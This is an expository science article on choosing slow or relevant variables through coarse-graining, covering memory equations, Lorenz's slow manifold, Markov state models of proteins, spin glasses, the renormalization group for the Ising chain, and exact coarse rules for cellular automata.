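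dx/dt = F(x(t)) + ∫₀ᵗ K(x(t − s), s) ds + n(t).

F is the average rate of change of x over all the microstates compatible with its present value. The noise n(t) starts as the difference between the actual rate and this average, then evolves by a modified version of the full dynamics that keeps only the part that cannot be predicted from x. The kernel K follows from n. The split between average and memory depends on how one averages over the hidden variables. In the example, if the observer estimates y as zero whatever the value of x, F is zero and x affects its own rate of change only through the memory term. If the observer assumes that y has already settled near x, F is −x.

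The equation is exact, but it is as hard to solve as the original system. It also holds for bad variables, such as the combined energy of every tenth molecule in a gas. The equation alone is therefore not enough to choose variables, but it does show that a bad choice leads to a long memory or large noise.

When K fades much faster than x changes, a function of the present state can replace the memory. If the noise also loses its correlations quickly, the result is a Markov process like Hasselmann's. Gottwald and colleagues show that both conditions hold in the limit of infinite timescale separation, provided that the fast variables are chaotic enough. The long-time tails in gases are an example of memory that fades too slowly to drop completely.

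If the memory is too long to drop, adding variables can remove it. In the example, putting y back leaves no memory, just as a description of a pendulum needs no memory once it includes the velocity. Researchers have used this approach for El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, adding variables one layer at a time until the remainder looks like pure noise.

If the underlying system is deterministic, even a memoryless law with noise for the slow variable x is not strictly closed, because someone who knew the exact microstate could calculate the noise in advance. With any realistic error in the fast variables, chaos limits how far ahead they could predict the noise to a few of the fast variables' characteristic times, which is short if x changes much more slowly.

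### Lorenz and the slow manifold of the atmosphere

Large weather patterns develop over days, while gravity waves, in which air oscillates under its own weight, take minutes to hours. In *The Swinging Spring*, Lynch compares the atmosphere to a weight on a stiff spring, which swings slowly and bounces quickly. If the spring is stretched by the right amount when the weight is released, the weight swings almost without bouncing. In early computer forecasts, small errors in the measured winds and pressures acted like a badly stretched spring and set off large false gravity waves.

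In 1980 Cecil Leith and Edward Lorenz proposed that the atmosphere has a slow manifold free of gravity waves, and that a forecast that started on it would stay on it. But Temam and Wirosoetisno, in *Slow Manifolds and Invariant Sets of the Primitive Equations*, report that in practice fast oscillations eventually appeared however carefully forecasters prepared the starting data.

Lorenz built a model with five variables in 1986 to study the problem. Three of them, u, v and w, describe slow motion, and the other two describe a gravity wave:

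ε dp/dt = −q

ε dq/dt = p + buv

If u and v were held fixed, p would oscillate around −buv forever, because nothing damps it. Vanneste explains in *Asymptotics of a Slow Manifold* that the eigenvalues of this fast motion are purely imaginary. Their real part is zero, so Fenichel's theorem does not apply.

A long dispute followed. In 1987 Lorenz and V. Krishnamurthy argued that the model has no slow manifold, and *Existence of a slow manifold in a model system of equations* (1991) offered a proof that it has one. The proof relies on the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which describes motion near an equilibrium, so it does not settle what happens farther away. The two sides also disagreed about what a slow manifold should do. *Initialization and the quasi-geostrophic slow manifold* argues that it need not attract nearby trajectories, since one that doesn't can still give approximately the right slow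 motion.

Later work answered much of the original question. One can calculate the slow manifold of Lorenz's model as a series in powers of ε, starting with p = −buv and q = 0. Vanneste shows that this series diverges, so adding terms improves the approximation only up to a point. Stopping at that point leaves an error that is exponentially small in 1/ε, and a trajectory that starts on the approximate manifold develops fast oscillations of about that size. In a 2004 solution of more realistic equations, slow motion creates gravity waves whose size is proportional to e^(−c/ε) for some constant c. Temam and Wirosoetisno consider this solution to rule out an exact slow manifold in general.

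In this setting ε is the Rossby number, which compares the Earth's rotation period with the time over which the flow changes. Vanneste estimates it at about 0.1 for the atmosphere at middle latitudes and 0.01 for the oceans. If c were 1, the factor e^(−c/ε) would be about 0.00005 for the atmosphere and 10^(−43) for the oceans. Temam and Wirosoetisno prove that viscosity brings the flow into an exponentially thin layer around a nearly slow manifold, although they have to assume a bound on the size of the solutions that nobody has proved.

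These errors seem too small to matter for most purposes. Roberts (2018) also argues that, for any system in the relevant class, there is another system arbitrarily close to it that has a slow manifold in a limited region. If so, whether a model has an exact slow manifold matters little in practice, because every model of the atmosphere is an approximation. The size of the Rossby number is the more serious limit. *The emergence of fast oscillations in a reduced primitive equation model* (2017) found that a model Lorenz published in 1980 has no fast oscillations over a range of Rossby numbers, but that strong ones appear abruptly beyond a critical value.

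### What closed models lose without a clear gap

In its scientific background to the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, which Hasselmann shared, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2021) asked whether climate is the slow manifold of weather. Hasselmann's argument holds only if little happens at timescales between those of weather and climate, and he thought the two were well separated. But *Stochastic Climate Theory and Modelling* (2014) states that the climate system has no scale separation, since some process is active at every timescale from seconds to millennia.

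Gottwald and colleagues report that closed models often remain reliable in simulations even when the separation of timescales is only moderate. Some methods don't assume such a separation. In *Model Reduction of Multivariate Geometric Brownian Motions*, Chen, Colangeli and colleagues (2026) look for a surface that the average motion never leaves, as we did with c = 1 + εc², and then choose the noise to fit. Such a surface can exist even when the other variables take nearly as long to reach it as the slow ones take to change, as in the case of ε = 0.2.

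Yuan Chen (2026), in *A Finite-Lag Markov Chain Model for Coarse-Graining Linear SDEs*, calculates what a closed model loses. In Chen's simplest case the observed variable is a mixture of a slow and a fast component, both driven by noise. A Markov chain predicts the observed variable one time step ahead from its present value alone. The chain has exactly the right long-run distribution, and exactly the right correlation between values one step apart. Over longer periods its correlations are too weak. For a mixture with equal weights, in which the fast component relaxes 100 times as quickly as the slow one, Chen's formulas give these errors after one unit of time, which is the relaxation time of the slow component:

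| Time step | Step compared with fast relaxation time | Shortfall in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 times as long | 1% |
| 0.1 | 10 times as long | 9% |
| 0.01 | equal | 46% |
| 0.001 | one tenth as long | 60% |

A shorter time step makes the model worse. At each step, the chain in effect replaces the hidden variable with a new random value consistent with the present observation. This causes little error if the hidden variable has had time to relax since the last step, but otherwise it discards information that still affects the future. Chen proves that widening the gap between the timescales does not help if the time step shrinks along with the fast relaxation time. The error disappears if one observes only the slow component, because that component is closed.

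A similar problem appears in Falasca's *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators* (2026). Falasca simulated a system with one slow and two fast variables and ε = 0.01, and trained neural networks on a very long record of the slow variable alone. The best of these one-variable models reproduced the slow variable's long-run distribution well, but the effects of a small push faded too slowly, which Falasca attributes to missing memory. Averaging the record over every ten time steps and retraining the model removed most of the discrepancy. Chen's result suggests that this helped because it made the time step several times longer than the fast variables' relaxation times, which were about 0.017 and 0.025. The original step was 0.01, and the averaged record's was 0.1.

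Falasca then modelled a 600-year run of a full climate simulation, using monthly averages of 20 large-scale patterns of sea surface temperature and of the net flow of energy at the top of the atmosphere. A month is long enough for the energy flow to respond to the sea, which takes about 20 days in the tropics. The model gave the right distribution for the strongest pattern, El Niño, but its correlations did not fade correctly, which again suggests missing memory. Falasca proposes adding slower ocean variables, representing memory explicitly, or averaging over three months instead of one. He thinks the choice depends on the question being asked, and knows of no general mathematical principle for making it from data alone.

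## How are slow variables found from data?

Chemists know the equations of motion for a protein in water well enough to simulate it atom by atom. But the system has at least ten thousand atoms, and the equations have no small parameter ε that would show which combinations of atomic positions change slowly. Researchers therefore run the simulation and estimate the slow variables from the results.

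### The transfer operator

The path of a single molecule is erratic, but a probability distribution over its microstates changes in a simpler way. Let p(x → y; τ) be the probability density for moving from microstate x to microstate y in a time τ, the lag. If ρ₀ is the starting distribution, the distribution one lag later is

ρ_τ(y) = ∫ ρ₀(x) p(x → y; τ) dx.

The transfer operator is the map from ρ₀ to ρ_τ. It is linear even when the forces between atoms are not, because an equal mixture of two starting distributions always becomes an equal mixture of their results. It therefore has eigenvalues and eigenfunctions, as a matrix does. Noé and Nüske (2012) explain in *A variational approach to modeling slow processes in stochastic dynamical systems* that, for a system in thermal equilibrium, the eigenvalues are real numbers with absolute value at most 1. The eigenvalue 1 belongs to the equilibrium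 distribution, which the operator leaves unchanged.

Each of the other eigenvalues λ has a function r of the microstate whose expected value one lag later is λ times its present value. Multiplying r by the equilibrium distribution gives the matching eigenfunction of the transfer operator, according to *Data-driven model reduction and transfer operator approximation* (2017). Two lags multiply the expected value by λ², three by λ³, and so on. For positive λ this is exponential decay with the relaxation time

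t = −τ / ln λ.

The slow modes are the functions with λ just below 1. For a conserved quantity, λ is exactly 1 and t is infinite.

Suppose a molecule has two shapes, A and B, and in each nanosecond it switches from A to B with probability 0.001 and from B to A with probability 0.003. In the long run it spends three quarters of its time in A. Any departure from that share is multiplied by 1 − 0.001 − 0.003 = 0.996 each nanosecond, so the relaxation time is t = −1/ln 0.996, or about 250 nanoseconds. With a lag of 10 nanoseconds the eigenvalue is 0.996^10, or about 0.961, and t = −10/ln 0.961 is again about 250 nanoseconds.

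### Searching for slow modes

Nobody can write down the transfer operator of a protein. Noé and Nüske get around this with a variational principle. Take any function f of the microstate and scale it to have mean 0 and variance 1 at equilibrium. It is then a sum of the functions r, with coefficients aᵢ whose squares add up to 1. The correlation between f now and f one lag later is

Σ aᵢ² λᵢ.

This correlation is a weighted average of the eigenvalues below 1, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and it reaches that value only if f is the slowest mode. An algorithm can therefore try many functions and keep the one with the highest correlation, which it estimates from the simulation alone. To find the next mode, it repeats the search among functions uncorrelated with the first.

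Even a fairly good candidate can give a very poor timescale. If 80% of the variance of f comes from a mode with λ = 0.99 and 20% from one with λ = 0.2, the correlation is 0.832, which gives a relaxation time of 5.4 lags instead of the true 99.5. With exact averages, the error is always an underestimate. With limited data, an algorithm that tries enough functions can also fit noise and overestimate the correlation.

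Researchers start from a list of features, such as distances between parts of the protein. If the algorithm considers only weighted sums of these features, the search reduces to a standard matrix problem called time-lagged independent component analysis, or TICA. Neural networks can search a wider class of functions. *Deflation reveals dynamical structure in nondominant reaction coordinates* (Husic and Noé, 2019) describes a later version of the principle that uses singular values instead of eigenvalues, for systems out of equilibrium.

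### Markov state models

A Markov state model approximates the transfer operator by a finite matrix. Researchers divide the possible shapes of a molecule into small cells and count how often a simulation in cell i is in cell j a fixed lag time later. They convert these counts into a matrix of transition probabilities, whose eigenvalues give the relaxation times.

Each row of the matrix depends only on what happens after a simulation starts in one cell, so many short simulations can replace a long one. This matters because, according to *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (Weare and Dinner, 2026), simulations with atomic resolution reach only 10 to 100 microseconds, while the molecular events it reviews take between a millisecond and several hours.

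The lag has to be long enough that the molecule's next move doesn't depend on how it entered its present cell. A molecule that has just crossed a boundary often crosses straight back, so at short lags the sequence of cells has memory. But the model cannot resolve anything faster than its lag. *Simultaneous coherent structure coloring facilitates interpretable clustering of scientific data* gives tens of nanoseconds as a typical lag for protein folding. The usual test is to compute the relaxation times at several lags. In the two-shape example they were the same at lags of 1 and 10 nanoseconds, as they should be for a Markov chain. If the sequence has memory, the estimated times are too short at short lags and level off once the lag is long enough.

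How long is enough also depends on how far ahead the model has to predict. For an equal mixture of one slow and one fast component, Chen proves that the relative error in the correlations stays below ε up to a time T if

lag / t_fast ≥ (T / t_slow) / (−ln(1 − ε)),

where t_fast and t_slow are the two relaxation times and the lag is no longer than T. For a 10% error over one slow relaxation time, a lag of 9.5 fast relaxation times is sufficient. Over five slow relaxation times the bound rises to about 47.

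### Trypsin and benzamidine

*Protein conformational plasticity and complex ligand-binding kinetics explored by atomistic simulations* (Plattner and Noé, 2015) studied trypsin, a digestive enzyme, and benzamidine, a small molecule that blocks it. The study used 543 simulations totalling 149.1 microseconds. Most lasted 100 nanoseconds, and none longer than 2 microseconds.

The distances between all pairs of trypsin's amino acids would have made 27,261 features, which was too many, so Plattner and Noé joined neighbouring amino acids into groups of two and measured distances between the groups. TICA reduced these distances to five slow combinations, and a clustering algorithm divided the five-dimensional space into 139 cells. These cells separated different shapes of the protein but did not clearly distinguish bound from unbound benzamidine. Plattner and Noé therefore split the cells by hand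 into 237, according to benzamidine's distance from its binding site.

The relaxation times levelled off at lags of 20 to 30 nanoseconds. At a lag of 30 nanoseconds, the model's predictions agreed with the simulations for times up to 1 microsecond. Six relaxation times were 400 nanoseconds or longer, and the seventh was below 150 nanoseconds. The longest was about 100 microseconds, 50 times the length of the longest simulation.

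Six slow modes and the equilibrium distribution together imply seven metastable states, which are regions the molecule rarely leaves on the timescale considered. The molecule has time to visit all of a region before leaving it, so each slow mode is nearly constant within the region. In the two-shape example, the slow mode is 1 in shape A and −3 in shape B, up to a constant factor.

Experiments support part of the model. Crystal structures of trypsin, its mutants or related enzymes match five of the six shapes the enzyme takes without benzamidine. The predicted binding rate agrees well with the measured one, but the predicted unbinding rate, 13,100 ± 10,900 per second, is too high. Plattner and Noé point out that the simulations contained few unbinding events.

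A model that keeps only the metastable states, and not the cells that were merged to form them, may not be closed. *Markov State Models Reveal a Two-Step Mechanism of miRNA Loading* describes a 480-cell model of the protein Argonaute that reproduced the simulations well at a lag of 20 nanoseconds. After the researchers merged the cells into seven states, the predicted dynamics were too fast, so they used the seven-state model only for illustration.

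### Valleys in a glass

Metastable states also explain why a glass can have stable properties without being in equilibrium. Shalizi and Moore discuss this mainly for spin glasses, magnetic materials in which some pairs of atomic magnets, or spins, have lower energy when they point the same way and others when they point opposite ways. No arrangement gives every pair its lower energy. The total energy therefore has many local minima, or valleys, and moving from one to another means passing through arrangements with higher energy.

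The typical time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height. If the atoms make one attempt per picosecond, crossing a barrier of 20 times the thermal energy takes about half a millisecond, 40 times takes nearly three days, and 60 times takes 3.6 million years. In an experiment lasting an hour, barriers above about 36 times the thermal energy are effectively infinite. Extending the experiment to a year raises this limit only to about 45.

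On any given timescale, a spin glass stays within a limited set of valleys in its energy landscape. Shalizi and Moore argue that the right macrovariables are the probabilities of finding it in each accessible valley. Its response to a magnetic field depends on how it was prepared, so it seems to have a long memory when these probabilities are left out. Its history affects the future only through the present probabilities, so a description that includes them doesn't need the history.

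The list of variables is long, because a large spin glass has an enormous number of valleys. Spin glasses also lack the single gap between slow and fast processes that trypsin had. Their response to a magnetic field changes with the field's frequency over sixteen orders of magnitude. Similarly, ordinary window glass breaks under a sudden blow but flows like a liquid over long enough times. The intended observation time determines which barriers count as infinite, and therefore which valleys are separate states.

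### Slow modes that nobody asked about

For trypsin, the slowest modes were changes of shape, not the binding that drug designers care about. Husic and Noé give a clearer example with villin, a protein fragment of 35 amino acids that folded and unfolded 34 times each in a 125-microsecond simulation. TICA ranked folding as the second-slowest mode. The slowest was a switch into and out of a rare misfolded shape, which they treated as an artefact because the simulation had sampled it poorly. A neural network limited to two states separated this shape, which made up 4.6% of the simulation, from everything else.

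They then removed the unwanted mode by subtracting from each feature the part that the mode predicts. The same kind of network, trained on the remainder, separated folded from unfolded structures, though it classified some misfolded ones as folded. They say that deciding that a process is undesired is subjective.

*Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* (2016) reports a similar result for the protein α3D. The slowest mode was a rare contraction between two amino acids that seemed unrelated to folding, and folding was the second slowest. The paper suggests treating such a result as a possible sign of too little data or errors in the simulated forces. This is sensible, but even with perfect data, the slowest process may not be the one that matters for a given purpose.

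One can instead define the variable by the transition being studied. In folding, for example, the committor is the probability that a molecule, starting from its present microstate, reaches the folded state before the unfolded one. It is 0 in the unfolded state, 1 in the folded state, and one half where the molecule is equally likely to reach either first. Weare and Dinner consider it arguably the best single variable for describing a transition. They give the example of a protein segment that moves in response to voltage across a cell membrane. The process appears to have two states when plotted against the electric charge that the segment moves, which experiments can measure, but five when plotted against the committor. This helps to explain why fluorescence experiments had found intermediate states that electrical ones missed.

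### Do learned variables preserve transition rates?

Chemists call a macrovariable of a molecule a collective variable. A demanding test of a collective variable is whether a closed model using only that variable gives the right rate of transitions between metastable states. In *Learning collective variables that preserve transition rates*, Sule, Mehta and Cameron (2025) trained neural networks to find variables that don't change when the molecule's stiff bonds vibrate. This resembles grouping states by fibre, because both ignore differences that disappear quickly.

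They tested the method on butane, a chain of four carbon atoms that twists around its middle bond between a straight and a bent shape. Chemists normally describe the twist by its angle, θ.

| Variables in the model | Transitions per nanosecond | Error |
|---|---|---|
| All atoms (reference) | 11.3 ± 0.8 | |
| Learned variable | 12.5 | 11% |
| θ | 14.1 | 25% |
| sin θ and cos θ together | 11.9 | 5% |
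| cos θ alone | 15.2 | 35% |

The learned variable is almost exactly a function of the angle θ, although it appears to perform better. Sin θ and cos θ together determine θ completely, so they group the microstates exactly as θ does and would give the same rate in an exact calculation. The gap between 11.9 and 14.1 must therefore come from numerical error, and it is larger than the learned variable's advantage over θ. The result is better evidence that the method can rediscover a good variable than that it can improve on one. Even this success depended on how Sule and colleagues aligned the molecule before training. With a different alignment, the learned variable failed to separate the two shapes at all.

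*Learning collective variables that respect permutational symmetry* (2025) is more cautious. It states that rates in the learned variables cannot be expected to match those of the full system, and uses the variables only to guide forward flux sampling, which divides the path between two states into stages and runs all-atom simulations from each stage to the next. A poor variable slows the calculation, but in principle the calculated rate is still that of the full dynamics.

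A long lag can also make estimated rates wrong, because a molecule may fold and unfold again during the lag, and a method that compares only the beginning and end misses the folding. Weare and Dinner describe a correction that accounts for the first arrival. In tests on villin, estimates with and without the correction were similar at short lags, but only the corrected estimates approached the reference rate at long lags.

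### Transitions missing from the data

Weare and Dinner also describe a study of how a pair of insulin molecules separates. Its simulations lasted 5 nanoseconds each and 94 microseconds in total, yet they gave an average time of about 100 milliseconds per transition, a thousand times the length of all the data. This was possible because the researchers knew which transition they were looking for and started the short simulations at points along it, which they had from earlier simulations that forced the pair apart.

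Without such knowledge, a simulation may never leave the valley where it starts. If 100 microseconds pass without a transition, we can be 95% confident that the average waiting time is longer than about 33 microseconds, but we can't put an upper limit on it.

Kozlowski and Grubmüller (2023), in *Uncertainties in Markov State Models of Small Proteins*, measured how the amount of simulation data affects these models. They ran 288 one-microsecond simulations of each of four small proteins and built more than 100,000 Markov state models from different amounts of data. For the smallest protein, the slowest relaxation time hardly depended on the amount of data. For two others, it rose gradually by a factor of almost 1,000 as the simulations reached new shapes.

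For the fourth, it jumped by a factor of about 100,000 when the data reached 8 microseconds. Some simulations had already reached the shapes responsible, but none had come back from them. The software discards cells with no observed return, since the model could enter them but never leave. Once the data contained enough returns, the cells were added to the model together.

The usual error bars capture little of the uncertainty. They come from a Bayesian calculation of which transition probabilities are compatible with the observed counts, but the version that Kozlowski and Grubmüller tested assigns probability zero to any direct transition between two cells that was never observed in either direction. The uncertainty estimated this way was one of the smallest they found, while differences between separate sets of simulations were on average about five times as large as the other sources of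 uncertainty.

Comparing separate sets is therefore a better check, but it can also mislead. For the three larger proteins, the disagreement between sets first grew as each set got longer, and began to shrink only after 4 to 8 microseconds. Very short sets agreed better because they had sampled so little.

The variational principle ranks functions by their correlations in the data, so it cannot find a slow mode that the data never sampled. A function that distinguishes the visited valley from an unvisited one is constant throughout the record, so it has no variance and the algorithm cannot score it. An exactly conserved quantity looks the same in a single simulation. The missing mode may well be slower than any the algorithm finds, because the rarest transitions are the easiest to miss. Omitting it barely affects predictions over times much shorter than the wait for the transition, provided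 that conditions stay the same. But if the material is heated, it may cross the barrier quickly, and the model contains no information about the other side.

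## What does the renormalization group count as relevant?

The renormalization group ranks quantities by how much they matter at large scales, whereas the methods for finding slow modes rank variables by how long they last. Kenneth Wilson put it into its modern form in the early 1970s to explain phase transitions, such as the loss of magnetism in a heated magnet. At the transition temperature, patches of aligned atoms occur in every size from a few atoms to the whole sample, so an explanation cannot rely on a gap between scales.

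A renormalization group step replaces each block of neighbouring parts in a system with a single new part, such as their average. It then rescales distances so that the new parts are as close together as the old ones were, and calculates the interaction strengths that describe them. Repeating this step gives a sequence of models at larger and larger scales, along which some parameters grow and others shrink towards zero.

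### Removing every second spin

The one-dimensional Ising chain is a row of spins, each +1 or −1. In equilibrium, the probability of an arrangement is proportional to

exp(K Σ sᵢsᵢ₊₁),

where K is the strength of the coupling between neighbours divided by the temperature. If K is positive, neighbours tend to agree. Singh and Singh (2024), in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains*, work through the case in which one removes every second spin instead of averaging blocks.

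Take three neighbouring spins and sum over the two values of the middle one. Since s₁s₂ is either +1 or −1, exp(Ks₁s₂) equals cosh K (1 + s₁s₂ tanh K). If we multiply this by the same expression for s₂ and s₃, the terms containing a single s₂ cancel in the sum, which leaves

2 cosh²K (1 + s₁s₃ tanh²K).

This is what a direct coupling between s₁ and s₃ would give, up to a constant factor. The remaining spins therefore form another Ising chain, with a coupling K′ that satisfies

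tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

| Steps | Original distance between neighbours | K | Correlation between neighbours (tanh K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Spins 16 places apart are almost independent. Removing spins is an exact step in one dimension, and *Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning* (2018) points out that it creates no new kinds of interaction. In two dimensions, removing a spin creates new kinds of interaction because it couples all of the spin's neighbours to each other. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) describes this proliferation as typical of the method, and it usually forces physicists to approximate.

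### Fixed points and scaling dimensions

A fixed point is a set of parameter values that the procedure leaves unchanged. The chain has one at K = 0, where the spins are independent, and one at infinite K, which corresponds to zero temperature. Every finite K moves toward zero, but a large K takes many steps because each step lowers it by only about 0.35. At K = 10, spins ten million places apart still agree 98% of the time.

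Near a fixed point, each step of the procedure usually multiplies each suitably chosen combination of parameters by a constant b^y, where b is the factor by which the step enlarges the scale. The combination is relevant if y is positive, irrelevant if y is negative and marginal if y is zero. Near zero temperature, tanh K equals 1 − δ for some small δ. Squaring it gives about 1 − 2δ, so δ doubles at each step. Since b is 2, y is 1 and temperature is relevant there. Near K = 0, squaring tanh K makes it shrink, so K is irrelevant there.

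Singh and Singh get a factor of 1 instead of 2 at zero temperature because they measure distance from the fixed point in K, which is infinite there. Their conclusion that the chain has no phase transition at any positive temperature still holds, because renormalization takes every finite K to zero.

Physicists call a local quantity, such as the spin at one place or the product of two neighbouring spins, an operator. At a critical point, where a continuous phase transition occurs, the correlation between an operator's values at two places a distance r apart falls as r^(−2Δ), where Δ is the operator's scaling dimension. In d dimensions, the parameter that multiplies the operator in the model has y = d − Δ, so operators whose correlations fall more slowly are more relevant. In the two-dimensional Ising model, Δ is 1/8 for the spin and 1 for the energy. Increasing the distance a hundredfold reduces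 the spin correlation to 32% of its value and the energy correlation to 0.01%.

### Why different materials behave alike

The two-dimensional Ising model has its critical point at K ≈ 0.441 on a square lattice and at K ≈ 0.275 on a triangular one, but the scaling dimensions at the two points are the same. The lattices differ in irrelevant parameters, which shrink as the scale grows, so both models approach the same fixed point. Physicists call this universality. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) gives the examples of magnets, fluids near the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable, and pairs of liquids that are about to separate. Near their critical points, the large-scale fluctuations in all three have the same statistics.

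The lattice type still affects where the transition happens, as the two values of K show. Changing microscopic details usually also shifts the relevant parameters slightly, and only this shift remains visible at large scales.

### Parameters that large-scale data cannot determine

The renormalization group classifies the parameters of a model, whereas conserved quantities and slow modes are functions of a system's state. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes parameter-space compression from state-space compression. If we know a magnet's temperature and magnetic field, we know how its fluctuations are distributed, but not which way a particular patch will point tomorrow.

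Machta and colleagues measured how much coarse observations reveal about microscopic parameters. They used Fisher information, which quantifies how well data distinguish one parameter value from a slightly different one. In their first model, particles on a line stay where they are or hop up to three sites in either direction, with one parameter for each of the seven possible moves. After one step, the particles' positions constrain each parameter equally well. After several steps, they mainly constrain the total number of particles, the average drift and the rate of spreading. Finer features of the hops have almost no effect on the positions, so nobody could infer the bond angle of a water molecule from a diffusion measurement.

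In *Information loss under coarse-graining*, Raju, Machta and Sethna (2017) derived the rate of loss for a similar model. If an observer records a particle's position only at every nth step, the information about the mean hop stays the same, because it depends only on the first and last recorded positions. Information about the variance falls as 1/n, about the asymmetry as 1/n² and about the next feature as 1/n³. An observer who looks at every hundredth step therefore needs a record 10,000 times as long to determine the asymmetry as well as one who looks at every step. This is the central limit theorem in another form, since a bell curve is fully determined by its mean and variance.

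The other model of Machta and colleagues was a 64 × 64 Ising lattice at its critical point, with a magnetic field and 12 couplings between nearby spins. They kept the full model but observed fewer and fewer of its spins. Information about the others shrank at every step, except for two combinations of the 13 parameters, the distance from the critical temperature and the field, about which information hardly decreased. Raju and colleagues derived the same pattern for a general class of equilibrium models. Relevant parameters grow under the renormalization group because of the rescaling. Coarse-graining preserves the information about them but can't add to it.

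Machta and colleagues found a similar hierarchy in models of cell signalling, radioactive decay and a neural network. Determining some parameter combinations in these models would take at least ten billion times as much data as determining the easiest one. Such models often have no clear separation of scales, so the renormalization group does not explain their hierarchy. The hierarchy also need not appear if experiments measure one parameter at a time. In *Beyond RG*, Strandkvist (2020) proposes following the Fisher information itself when a system does not look similar at different scales. *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (2024) warns that the renormalization group does not necessarily move along the directions that data determine least well, so the two ways of simplifying a model can differ.

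### What a region reveals about distant regions

In the examples so far, a physicist decided how to summarise each block. Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, derived the summary from a principle. They divide a system into a region V, a buffer next to it and the environment E beyond the buffer. A good summary H of the region reveals a lot about the environment while keeping little else. The information bottleneck, a method from compression theory, chooses the H that minimises

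I(V; H) − β I(H; E),

where I is mutual information and β sets how much a bit about the environment is worth. If β is small, the best summary keeps nothing. At a certain threshold it starts to keep one feature, and as β rises further it adds others.

Gordon and colleagues show that the first feature is the operator with the lowest scaling dimension Δ, which is the most relevant one in the renormalization group. Signals carried by other operators fade faster as they cross the buffer. Near the threshold, on a cylinder with circumference L and a buffer of length B, each bit kept about the region gives roughly e^(−4πΔB/L) bits about the environment. In the two-dimensional Ising model with B = L, this factor is 0.21 for the magnetization and 0.0000035 for the energy, and the ratio between them grows as the buffer gets longer.

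The derivation assumes short-range interactions, a cylindrical system, a buffer much longer than the circumference, and compression so strong that little more than the first feature survives. The link to scaling dimensions also requires a large circumference and a conformal field theory, the kind of theory that describes critical points. Gordon and colleagues checked the predicted summary numerically for a critical Ising cylinder and found excellent agreement. But the cylinder had a circumference of only three spins, so the check supports the formula for the summary more than it supports the large-scale limit.

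The feature in this check was the magnetization at the region's edge. With short-range interactions, the interior affects the environment only through the edge. *Renormalization group and long-range conditional mutual information in hierarchical models* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, that a coarse-graining step must preserve all of a region's mutual information with everything outside it. In the Ising chain, keeping the two end spins of each block would satisfy this criterion, but keeping only the block's average would not.

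### Relevance depends on what one wants to predict

Gordon and colleagues state that features are relevant only relative to a task. In their method the task is to predict a distant region, and a different task can rank features differently. For example, neighbours tend to disagree in an Ising chain with K = −1. Removing every second spin gives K′ = +0.66, the same as for K = +1, because spins two places apart tend to agree in both chains. If the task is to determine whether neighbours in the original chain tend to agree, this one step removes the information needed. Removing two of every three spins would preserve it, because tanh K′ is then (tanh K)³, which has the same sign as tanh K.

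Kline and Palmer (2021), in *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group*, make the dependence explicit for variables with bell-curve distributions. Two successive bottleneck compressions combine into one, as two renormalization steps do. If b = β/(β − 1), the values of b multiply, so two compressions with β = 3 (b = 1.5) are equivalent to one with β = 1.8 (b = 2.25). In the renormalization group b is a ratio of lengths, but here it involves no distances, and the choice of what to predict determines which variations count as large-scale.

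A system can also have several notions of scale at once. In *Multi-Relevance*, Kline and Palmer (2023) built a model that mixes two components, each with its own ordering of collective variables and its own two relevant parameters. One can analyse each component separately if they occupy well-separated parts of state space, but if they overlap completely, a single analysis of the whole finds three relevant parameters instead of four. Principal component analysis, which ranks combinations of variables by their variance, can oversimplify in the same way. Kline and Palmer expect this to matter for networks of neurons, whose collective states may each need different variables.

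Most of these results concern snapshots of systems in equilibrium and don't show how a variable changes over time. But Raju and colleagues mention applications of the renormalization group to avalanches and turbulence, and *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes a related method that looks for features with long-range correlations in time instead of space. This is close to the search for slow modes, though a feature that predicts the distant future well isn't necessarily closed.

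### Exact coarse rules for cellular automata

*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, by Israeli and Goldenfeld, applies the block procedure to dynamics and tests whether the coarse-grained description is closed. They studied the 256 elementary cellular automata, in which each cell is 0 or 1 and its next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. They grouped cells into blocks of N, looked at every Nth step and required the commuting rule to hold exactly for every starting row.

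They tried every non-trivial way to assign a 0 or 1 to each possible block of two, three or four cells, rather than assuming that averages or majority votes would be the right summaries. There are 14 such ways for blocks of two, 254 for blocks of three and 65,534 for blocks of four. A second search allowed more than two coarse values. It merged two block patterns, then merged any others that the commuting rule forced together, and stopped when the rule held. The attempt failed if all the patterns ended up in one group.

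The searches found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 automata. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions made by swapping left with right or 0 with 1. Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether these 16 have no coarse description or whether the searches had too little computing power to find one.

The reduction of rule 146 to rule 128, which gives a block of three the value 1 only if all its cells are 1, works like this for a run of fifteen 1s:

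| Step of rule 146 | Cells | Coarse values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 111 111 111 111 111 000 | 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 001 011 111 111 111 110 100 | |
| 2 | 010 001 111 111 111 100 010 | |
| 3 | 101 010 111 111 111 010 101 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |

One step of rule 128 takes the first coarse row to the last. The irregular pattern that spreads outwards never contains three consecutive 1s, so it does not appear in the coarse description.

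Israeli and Goldenfeld use their own definition of "relevant", in which a distinction between two block patterns is relevant if it affects the later fine-grained row and irrelevant otherwise. The step from rule 146 to rule 128 discards distinctions that are relevant in this sense. Another coarse description of rule 146 discards only irrelevant distinctions, but with blocks of six cells it still needs 62 of the 64 possible patterns. Israeli and Goldenfeld see the existence of several valid descriptions as supporting Shalizi and Moore's view that the choice of description depends on both the dynamics and the observer.

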